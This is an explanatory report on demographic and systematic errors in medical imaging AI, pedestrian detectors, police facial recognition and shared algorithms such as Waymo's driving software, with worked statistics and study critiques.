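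A shortcut is a feature that is correlated with the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. Suppose that 20% of the older patients in a hospital's records have a certain lung disease, but only 5% of the younger ones, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds of disease by four. If the model can recognise age from the image, the same shadow will give an older patient a score of 50% and a younger patient a score of 17%. With a threshold of 30%, the model will flag only the older patient. The scores are calibrated for that hospital, yet the model will miss a larger share of ill patients among the young than among the old. In a hospital where the disease is equally common at all ages, the scores for young people would be too low.

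Some evidence suggests that real models do this. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes tests of chest X-ray models that could also predict a patient's sex, race and age. The models that predicted these best tended to have the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if the models used shortcuts. The researchers could narrow the gaps by retraining, though Lab Manager reports that this worked best when the new patients resembled those in the training data. ReachMD's *Uncovering Bias in AI Pathology Models* (2025) reports that Harvard researchers found a similar problem in models that diagnose cancer from tissue slides, mainly for lung and breast cancer.

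### A chest X-ray model and three radiologists

Underdiagnosis means labeling an ill person healthy. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models underdiagnosed Black patients more often than others. Those models had learned from disease labels, which may carry doctors' own biases. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines CheXzero, a newer model that learned without such labels by matching X-rays from a Boston hospital with radiologists' reports on them. To check for pneumonia, a user gives CheXzero one sentence saying that the patient has pneumonia and another saying that the patient does not, and the model calculates which fits the X-ray better.

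The researchers used five collections of X-rays, three from the US and one each from Spain and Vietnam, with about 859,000 images in total. They compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 images from Stanford. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.94 for three common findings, including fluid around the lungs. But for all three findings, its miss rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did, especially between Black women and white men.

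That comparison includes few Black patients. They appear in about 5% of the images in the full Stanford collection, so a sample with the same mix would include only about 36 images of Black patients, and not all of those patients would have the disease in question. Yet the paper reports that the odds of seeing such differences by chance are as low as 1 in 10²⁰⁶. Figures this extreme probably come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the same images as independent evidence.

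In the much larger Boston collection, Yang and colleagues measured how often CheXzero reported "no finding" for patients whose records listed one. It made this mistake more often for women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40, and the rate was higher still for Black women. Among women, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80. The group sizes match those of the whole Boston collection, which suggests that the analysis included images used to train CheXzero, but the pattern was similar in collections from other hospitals. Alluhaibi's review of diagnostic AI, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), found that peer-reviewed studies of the Boston and Stanford data reported gaps of 6 to 28 percentage points in the share of ill patients detected.

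The Spanish collection allowed a test on 48 findings. The gap in miss rates between women and men was more than 5 percentage points for 31 of them, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was more than 20 points for 45. For breathing tubes in the neck, the age gap was 100 points, so CheXzero detected every tube in one age group and none in the other. A gap this large suggests that one group contained very few patients with a tube.

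Yang and colleagues also tested how well a patient's sex, age and race can be predicted from CheXzero's internal numbers. They took 480 Boston X-rays, balanced by these characteristics, and trained a simple classifier on the numbers. Its AUC was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for people aged 18 to 40, 0.78 for Black patients and 0.83 for Black women. Three experienced radiologists who looked at the same images did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. The comparison was uneven because the classifier was trained on labelled examples and the radiologists were not. The test also doesn't show whether CheXzero uses this information when it diagnoses disease.

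CheXzero, which learned without disease labels, still had gaps between patient groups. Its gaps were smaller than those of a conventional model of similar accuracy on the Boston data, but generally larger elsewhere. Adding the patient's group to the sentences narrowed the gaps for some findings, but not for pneumonia.

### Noisy labels and different illnesses

Some of these gaps may come from the test rather than the model. In the Boston collection, a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have found errors in the labels of another large collection built this way. If a group has more healthy patients mislabelled as ill, it will seem to be underdiagnosed more often.

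This can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues also found gaps on images that doctors had labelled by hand. But hand-made labels can also be wrong. Radiologists supplied the reference answers for the Stanford images by reading the same X-rays, so a disease that radiologists tend to overlook would count as absent. That may make the three radiologists in the comparison look better than they are.

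The groups may also have different illnesses. Suppose a model misses 10% of obvious cases and 50% of faint ones in both groups. If three-quarters of the ill patients in group A have obvious disease, the model will miss 20% of them. If only a quarter of those in group B do, it will miss 40%. The label "no finding" is especially prone to this problem because its opposite covers everything from a small nodule to a lung full of fluid. But fainter disease should be harder for radiologists to see too, and their gaps on the Stanford images were smaller, so differences in illness probably don't explain all of CheXzero's gaps there.

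In the Boston data, the groups that CheXzero wrongly called healthy more often were also those it wrongly called ill less often. If their X-rays were less clear, we would expect more errors of both kinds. The pattern suggests that CheXzero gives these groups lower scores overall, as in the example with the faint shadow.

The same thing happened with a model that detects blocked airways from chest X-rays, described in *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* (2026). Its detection rate was 32 points lower for Asian patients than for white patients, but its false alarm rate was also 14 points lower. Its detection rate was 46 points lower for patients aged 18 to 44 than for those aged 65 to 74. In both comparisons, the disease was less common in the group with more misses. A hospital could find more of these patients by lowering the threshold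 for their group, but this would also cause more false alarms. If the model missed them because the images were unclear, the hospital would need better images.

### Breast screening and other commercial systems

CheXzero is a research model, but some of the best recent evidence on systems closer to routine use comes from breast screening. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system on past scans of 115,973 women from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those that became apparent only later. The system flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer, while the first doctor or radiographer to read the scan flagged 43.7%. The false positive rate was 5.7% for the system and 4.8% for the human reader.

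The researchers found no notable differences between the system and the human reader by age, ethnicity, breast density or neighbourhood deprivation. A screening service can use this comparison to judge whether switching to AI would disadvantage any group, but not whether all groups get equally good results. If the system and the reader both missed more cancers in dense breasts, their results would still look alike.

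Small numbers are a problem even in a study of this size. For the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the system's detection rate was 4.8 points lower than the reader's. At the study's overall cancer rate, about 20 of these women would have had cancer, so the shortfall is roughly one woman. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), a study of 45,602 women, also found no notable differences between groups, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025), a US study of women who went on to have a biopsy, found no significant gaps by age, race or breast density, but it included only 202 patients.

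Kelly and colleagues did find a clear systematic error linked to equipment. The system flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer. When it was run at 12 London sites without affecting anyone's care, it at first flagged 11% to 12% of women, while human readers flagged 4% to 5%, so the researchers had to raise the threshold for flagging. If clinics that serve different communities use different machines, an error like this could produce a gap between ethnic groups, even if the model has learned nothing about ethnicity.

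For most commercial products, there is too little published evidence to tell whether they perform worse for some groups of patients. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 studies gave both the number of patients in each group and the product's results for them, and recent studies were not significantly more likely to report group results than older ones. Regulatory approval does not establish that a product works equally well for every group.

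A good average can hide a great deal. Walston and colleagues calculate the worst result that a group could have:

lowest possible detection rate = 1 − (1 − overall detection rate) / group's share of patients

One widely studied chest X-ray product detected 84% of cases on average. If women made up 47% of the ill patients and the product detected every case in men, it would have detected only 66% of cases in women. If a group made up 14% of the ill patients, the product could have missed every case in that group and still averaged 84%. These are worst-case limits rather than estimates, but only separate results for each group can rule them out.

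Only 7 of the 87 publications that Alluhaibi reviewed described checking for gaps between groups once a system was in use. Such gaps could harm patients in hospitals that use AI to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, because a patient whom the system wrongly labels healthy goes to the back of the queue.

### Children on the street

Pedestrian detectors draw a box around each person they find in a picture of a street. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight detectors popular in research on self-driving cars. Their 8,311 pictures, taken from four datasets, showed 19,524 adults and 591 children whose age the researchers could judge by eye. A person counted as detected if the detector's box overlapped enough with the correct one. The final version, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), corrected some of the results.

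| Gap in average miss rates | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Between children and adults | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |
| Between women and men | 1.10 points | 1.19 points |
| Between dark-skinned and light-skinned people | 7.52 points | 0.44 points |

In the final version, the eight detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults. The gap appeared in all eight, including the most accurate. Cascade R-CNN missed about 5% of adults but 27% of children. The least accurate detector, PRNet, missed about 44% of adults and 61% of children. The two gaps are similar in percentage points, but Cascade R-CNN was about five times as likely to miss a child as an adult, while PRNet was only 1.4 times as likely.

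The gap between women and men depended on the light. In the first version of the paper, the detectors missed about 20% of both by day, but 40.1% of women and 36.6% of men at night. The final version also reports a larger gap for women at night. Rain raised the miss rate from 18% to 29% for adults and from 39% to 51% for children, so the gap between them barely changed, though very few children appeared in the rainy pictures.

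The claim about skin tone attracted the most attention and has held up worst. In the first version, nearly all of the 7.52-point gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which each missed 39% of dark-skinned people and about a tenth of light-skinned people. The other six had an average gap of about a quarter of a point. In the final version, YOLOX and RetinaNet have much lower miss rates, and in most conditions they miss light-skinned people slightly more often than dark-skinned people.

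By then the original figure had spread. *The Engineer* reported that the gap was largely due to training pictures showing mostly light-skinned people. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), classed the finding as an incident on the reasoning that cars on the road probably had similar faults. An older study by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern had found detectors 2.8% less precise for darker-skinned people in low light. A gap may therefore exist for some detectors and conditions, but there is no longer good evidence of a large gap in general.

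### Size, posture and obstruction

Children are probably harder to detect mainly because they are small. In an image, a 1.1-metre child 30 metres from the camera looks as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 46 metres. Li and colleagues found that both children and undetected people tended to have small boxes. This supports the explanation, but a stronger test would compare children and adults whose boxes are the same size. Even if that test showed no gap, the danger to children would remain, because a child who looks as tall as an adult is closer to the car.

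Li and colleagues also checked whether the small number of children had distorted the results. They discarded up to 80% of the adults at random, and the gap hardly changed. We would expect this, since removing adults at random from the test pictures doesn't alter the average chance of missing one. The check can't show whether the detectors would do better with more children in their training pictures.

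*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of posture and obstruction on a much larger scale. The researchers used 194,909 images of pedestrians from 31 European cities, marked with the positions of 17 points on the body, such as the knees and eyes, and whether each point was visible. A program used these marks to work out whether the person's legs were together and elbows bent. The researchers then ran eight detectors, some newer than those in Li and colleagues' study. The table shows the average difference in miss rates when the detectors ignored any box with a confidence score below 0.25. The overall miss rate at that setting was 22.5%.

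| Comparison | Increase in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden, compared with visible | 21.1 points |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden, compared with visible | 12.2 points |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden, compared with visible | 4.7 points |
| Legs straight and together, compared with apart or bent | 6.8 points |
| Seen from the side, compared with from behind | 6.3 points |
| Seen from the side, compared with from the front | 3.0 points |
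| Elbows straight, compared with bent | 4.9 points |

People seen from the side are often crossing the road, so missing them is especially dangerous. The figures for hidden joints show how much harder it is to detect people whose lower body is hidden. They don't isolate the effect of each joint, because a parked car that hides a person's ankles often hides the knees as well.

To find out whether size explained these differences, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, about half of the total. Every difference kept its direction, and the average differences for posture and viewing angle changed by less than 1.5 points. Size therefore doesn't explain why detectors miss people with their legs together. Nor does rarity seem to explain all the differences. People with straight elbows were three times as common as people with bent elbows, yet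 the detectors missed them more often. (The detectors had learned from other pictures, but the same is probably true there.)

The study did not record who was a child, so it can't show how much of the age gap comes from size or obstruction. Size and obstruction could easily combine, since a car bonnet that hides an adult's legs may hide most of a child. More accurate detectors may not be enough to close the gap. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest differences between postures in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, it was among the most accurate detectors but had a larger gap between children and adults than several much less accurate ones.

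### From single pictures to moving cars

All these tests used research detectors and single camera pictures. A complete driving system usually follows people across many pictures, and many systems also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Because lidar supplies its own light, darkness affects it much less than a camera. A child still reflects fewer pulses than an adult at the same distance, however. A miss rate of 44% in single pictures therefore doesn't mean a self-driving car would miss 44% of children.

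Tracking helps more when errors are random than when they are systematic. If a detector missed a child at random in 44% of pictures, the chance of missing the same child in ten pictures in a row would be about 1 in 3,700. But consecutive pictures are very similar. A child half-hidden behind a parked car in one picture will usually be half-hidden in the next, so the detector may miss the child in all ten. Complete driving systems can repeat an error in the same situation, as robotaxis have done with stopped school buses.

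Single pictures also can't show when a car would react. If a detector misses a child at 60 metres but finds the same child at 40, a slow-moving car may still have plenty of time to stop, but at higher speeds the lost 20 metres could determine whether the car hits the child. To measure the risk to children, testers would have to send a complete car towards child-sized and adult-sized dummies in the same positions, by day and at night, and record how far away it began to brake.

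## False matches in police facial recognition

A pedestrian detector does harm mainly by missing people, but facial recognition can also harm people by picking out the wrong person, because officers may stop or arrest someone who merely looks like a suspect.

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. In live use, cameras scan passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If there is a match, an officer nearby has moments to decide whether to stop the person. In retrospective use, investigators search a database of photos for a face from an existing picture, such as a still from a security camera.

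A false alert from live facial recognition affects a passer-by, while a false match in a retrospective search affects someone whose photo is in the database. That person may have been nowhere near the crime and may never learn that the search took place.

### From a face to a score

A neural network converts each photo of a face into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Developers train it on many photos of many people, adjusting it until two photos of the same person produce similar lists and photos of different people produce dissimilar ones. A common way to compare lists a and b is:

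similarity = (a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. If each face had only two numbers, the lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) would have a similarity of 0.6.

A retrospective search calculates this score for every photo in the database and lists the highest first. Some photo always comes first, even if the person isn't in the database. To avoid getting a stranger's photo every time this happens, the police can set a threshold and ignore any photo that scores below it. Each company uses its own scale, so a threshold of 0.6 on one system may be stricter than 0.8 on another.

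### One threshold, two false match rates

Suppose a live system scans 50,000 innocent people from each of two groups. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 people in group A and 5 in 1,000 in group B, it will produce 50 false alerts for group A and 250 for group B. If it also scans 20 people on the watchlist from each group and flags them all, 29% of the alerts for group A will be correct, but only 7% for group B.

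A small difference in scores can cause a large difference in false match rates. Suppose innocent people's highest scores against the watchlist follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points in each group. If the average is about 5 points higher in group B, a threshold that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 people in group A will flag about 5 in 1,000 in group B. Training data is one likely cause of the difference in scores. A network trained on few faces from a group may learn fewer of the details that distinguish them, so it gives strangers in that group more similar lists of numbers.

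Raising the threshold by 5 points would cut the false alerts to about 8 in group A and 50 in group B. The difference between the groups would fall from 200 people to about 42, but group B's rate would be six times group A's. The miss rate for wanted people would also rise, from about 2% to 7% if their scores average 20 points above the old threshold with the same spread.

Blur, poor light and awkward angles add random errors to the scores. If these errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, the original threshold would produce about 140 false alerts for group A and 530 for group B. Clearer pictures would only bring these numbers back down to the original 50 and 250. In practice, blur can also lower the scores of true matches, which leads to more misses. Blur can be systematic too, as when a badly placed camera blurs every face that passes it.

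### What NIST has found

NIST, which tests algorithms that companies submit, has found that false positive rates can differ between groups by a factor of ten or a hundred, according to *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the top-performing system as of March 2025. Among men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50, the system's false positive rate was very low. Among women from West Africa who were older than 65, it was 358 times that rate.

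The figure of 358 compares two extreme groups, and a ratio alone doesn't show how common the errors are. If the men's rate were one in a million comparisons, the women's would be about 1 in 2,800. The women's rate might be acceptable for unlocking a phone, which takes a single comparison. But searching 180,000 photos takes 180,000 comparisons, so even at the men's rate, a search would have about a 16% chance of at least one false match if the comparisons were independent.

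Algorithms also differ a great deal. In its 2019 study, NIST found that some search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives between groups, and that those with the smallest gaps were also among the most accurate. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no large gap between Asian and white faces, which supports the explanation based on training data. Singal (2026) reports that vendors' overall accuracy has since converged (*NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*) but that the gaps between groups persist (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

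### The test of Britain's national police database

The most detailed public evidence about a system used by police comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory, Britain's national centre for measurement, tested the version of Cognitec's software that police use to search the Police National Database.

The study recruited 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and took about ten photos of each, including selfies and pictures in the style of police custody photos. It then searched for them in a database of about 180,000 real custody photos, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. The database also contained a photo of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in another 3,914, so any match in those was false.

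When the right person was in the database, the software ranked that person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so the ranking was almost perfect for every group. Differences between groups appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold. In the table, "found" means the correct photo was among the top two and scored above the threshold. The other columns show how often a search for someone who wasn't in the database returned a false match.

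| Threshold | Found | All | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
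| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The false positive rate also varied by age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

For Asian people, the pattern looks like a simple upward shift in scores. A threshold of 0.85 for them would give almost the same results as 0.80 for white people. The software would find 99.2% of Asian people with a false positive rate of 0.2%, compared with 98.7% of white people with a rate of 0.04%. A higher threshold works less well for Black women, because the software was worse at telling them apart and changing the threshold can't fix that. At 0.85, it found 98.0% of Black women with a false positive rate of 1.2%, while at 0.80 it found 98.6% of white women with a rate of 0.1%.

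The false matches also seem to have clustered on particular people. If the searches for Black women had been independent of one another, the standard error of the 9.9% figure would be about 1.2 percentage points, but the laboratory reports 2.6. Some women's photos must have produced false matches repeatedly, while others produced few or none. In live use, a woman who resembles someone on the watchlist could set off an alert whenever she walks past the camera.

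The results also depend on whom police search for. The laboratory recalculated who would appear as the top false match if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the people wrongly returned, compared with about 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests. But these shares come from a database with equal numbers of each group. The real database probably contains far fewer photos of Black women than of white men, which would leave fewer Black women to match by mistake.

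### The official response

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published with the test results, acknowledges that the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was 10%, and it rose steeply at lower thresholds.

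The Home Office had bought a new algorithm and planned to try it in police work in early 2026. It said the algorithm could be used at settings with no significant variation between groups. Police leaders reissued the guidance on checking matches by eye. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said it was unhappy that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

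The software was also old. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Police pressure was another reason for the bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully pressed to keep using a system known to be biased.

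### What the inspectors found

The Home Office also asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine how police use retrospective searches. CaraComp summarises the findings, which the inspectorate published in November 2026. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That percentage does not measure how many of the possible matches were correct.

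The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough other checks. Police didn't always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without a record of why. Forces had also kept custody photos that they should have deleted, which exposes people who shouldn't be in the database to false matches.

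Poor image quality adds to the problem. The laboratory's volunteers posed for photos that were in focus, but investigators often have only a blurred frame from a security camera. The stored photos can be poor too. A review in Scotland found that a "sizeable portion" of images collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

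### How a false match becomes an arrest

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for the 2018 theft of watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using a grainy still from the shop's security video had returned an old driving licence photo of Williams. A detective put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security worker who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams, and the police held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop making arrests based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a line-up.

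The line-up was weak confirmation of the match because it mostly repeated the software's comparison. The software had searched a huge collection of photos for the face most like the one in the video, and the worker then did the same with the photos in the line-up. If the software picks an innocent person, that person will tend to look like the culprit to a human too. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as phone records or a work rota, is a much better check.

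Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A search had returned an old police photo of Woodruff, and the victim had picked it out of a line-up. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. In another case, a grandmother spent six months in jail because of a wrong match, according to CaraComp.

These cases show that several people can fail to catch a false match, but not how often this happens. Ten wrongful arrests would be 1 in every 1,000 searches if police had made 10,000 searches, and 1 in every 100,000 if they had made a million. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that New York's police alone ran about 26,000 searches, with gaps in oversight. The number of wrongful arrests is also uncertain, because an innocent person may never find out that a face match led to their arrest.

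Most of the people in the known US cases are Black, but the cases alone cannot show how much of the harm comes from a racial gap in the software. The pattern could also come from a database with a large share of Black people, or from police searching more often for Black suspects. To separate these explanations, police would have to record every search, the race of each person it returned, and what happened next.

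### Strict settings and human checks

Police and vendors reply that good algorithms at strict settings make few errors, and that people check every match. For live use, good evidence supports the first claim. According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office, London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, 10 of them false. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, or 3 in a million, far below the rates in the example with 50,000 people. A live trial in Western Australia produced nine wrong alerts from 1.38 million faces, or about 1 in 150,000, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026).

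Nine or ten false alerts are too few to measure a gap between groups. At these rates, even a fivefold gap would affect only a handful of people, but they would still face an unjustified stop. The published totals can also be hard to check. *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, from the civil liberties group Statewatch, notes that the Metropolitan Police announced a single false alert from almost half a million faces in Croydon without releasing the full evaluation. Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

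The reply is weaker for retrospective searches. At a threshold of 0.90, the laboratory found no false positives in any group, but its test included only 60 Black women. With so few, it could have found none even if the true rate among Black women were as high as about 5%. The strict threshold also led the software to miss some groups more often than others. It found 99% of Asian men but only 83% of Black men.

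The national database holds about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many as the laboratory searched. If the chance of a false match per image stayed the same, the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to nearly 20%. This estimate is rough because the real database has a different mix of people and investigators use worse pictures, but a threshold that produces few false matches in a small test may produce many more in a national search.

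Human checks reduce the harm but don't necessarily make it more equal. If reviewers caught 90% of each group's false alerts in the earlier example, 5 would remain in group A and 25 in group B, still a ratio of five to one. The Home Office requires investigators to look for other evidence before acting on a match, but the inspectors found that some officers hadn't done enough. The ICO's audits of five forces also found weaker compliance with data protection rules in retrospective use than in live use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

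## One system used in many places: robotaxi fleets and job screening

All the British police forces that search the national photo database use the same software, so they share its weaknesses. Taxis that run one company's driving program also share weaknesses, as do employers that buy one company's screening tool. Researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Copying a system can make the same error recur in many places, or for the same person, even though it doesn't raise the system's error rate.

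### Why separate mistakes partly cancel

Suppose 1,000 well-qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them, for a total of 1,000 wrongful rejections. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so probably nobody is rejected by all five. If all five use one frozen model and give it the same information, they all reject the same 200 people, who experience systemic rejection, meaning rejection by every decision-maker they apply to.

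Human mistakes are not fully independent either, since recruiters read the same CVs and may share the same prejudices. A standard formula gives the number of independent estimates that would be as precise, on average, as a set of correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of estimates and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Ten recruiters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent recruiters. At a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to only 1.2.

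### How a better tool can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a more accurate algorithm can reduce the total value of the people hired, which the paper calls welfare, when every employer uses it. In the paper's model, two employers take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff, whose mistakes are independent of the other employer's, or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either employer's staff.

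For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either employer. Each employer hires one person, and the order in which they choose is random. An employer's staff rank the candidates correctly 70% of the time and in reverse order 30% of the time. The algorithm ranks them correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order 20% of the time.

| Who ranks the candidates | Average value each employer hires | Chance that nobody hires the best candidate |
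|---|---|---|
| Both employers' own staff | 5.13 each | 9% |
| The algorithm for one, staff for the other | 5.82 with the algorithm, 4.82 with staff | 6% |
| The algorithm for both | 5.00 each | 20% |

Each employer does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does. If the other relies on staff, the algorithm gives 5.82 instead of 5.13, and if the other uses the algorithm, it gives 5.00 instead of 4.82. But when both choose it, each gets 5.00, which is less than the 5.13 each would get if both relied on staff. When the algorithm is wrong, both employers pass over the best candidate, whereas a second team of recruiters often spots the person the first team missed.

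The result depends on how much each candidate is worth. If the middle one were worth 8 instead of 2, two employers sharing the algorithm would average 8.0 each, while two relying on their staff would average only about 6.9. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of welfare in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture.

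Applicants may benefit on average from monoculture, though those who get no offers do not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Peng and Garg that employers hire about as many people with or without monoculture, but that under monoculture the people who get offers have more choice about where to work.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, a robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, installs the same driving software in thousands of cars. In mid-September 2025, a new release reached most of its driverless fleet. Waymo later described the fault in a filing to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The software already had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the new release changed how it predicted the behaviour of other road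 users. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, which tell drivers to wait because children may be crossing.

On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped for a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October and judged that similar incidents had probably happened already, because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

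In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars from the start of the school year to November, or about 1.5 a week. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district said five happened after Waymo said on 5 November that it had updated the software. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. However, Waymo installed the main fix gradually, between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five cars may still have had the faulty version.

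The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when buses pick up and drop off children. On 24 November the regulator asked whether Waymo would do so, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend its service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, but on 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

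The incidents continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, says that six vehicles passed the bus without a crash. Four went by while the Waymo car was waiting, and another followed it.

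This looks like a different fault from the one in the recall, because the car stopped correctly and a person gave the wrong answer. One worker's mistake affects one car, but if the software lets a single wrong answer override a correct stop, every car in the fleet has that weakness.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since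 March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Waymo's statement and NHTSA's count can both be true, because the later incidents may have happened between November and March, and not every incident leads to a citation.

Sharing software also makes a correction easy to spread, though the correction helps only if it addresses the real cause. Waymo updated every affected car within 13 days, and nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. It also issued an interim update after finding that its cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. According to NHTSA (2026), every affected car had that update by 20 April 2026, although a permanent remedy was still in development.

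### Comparing the fleet with human drivers

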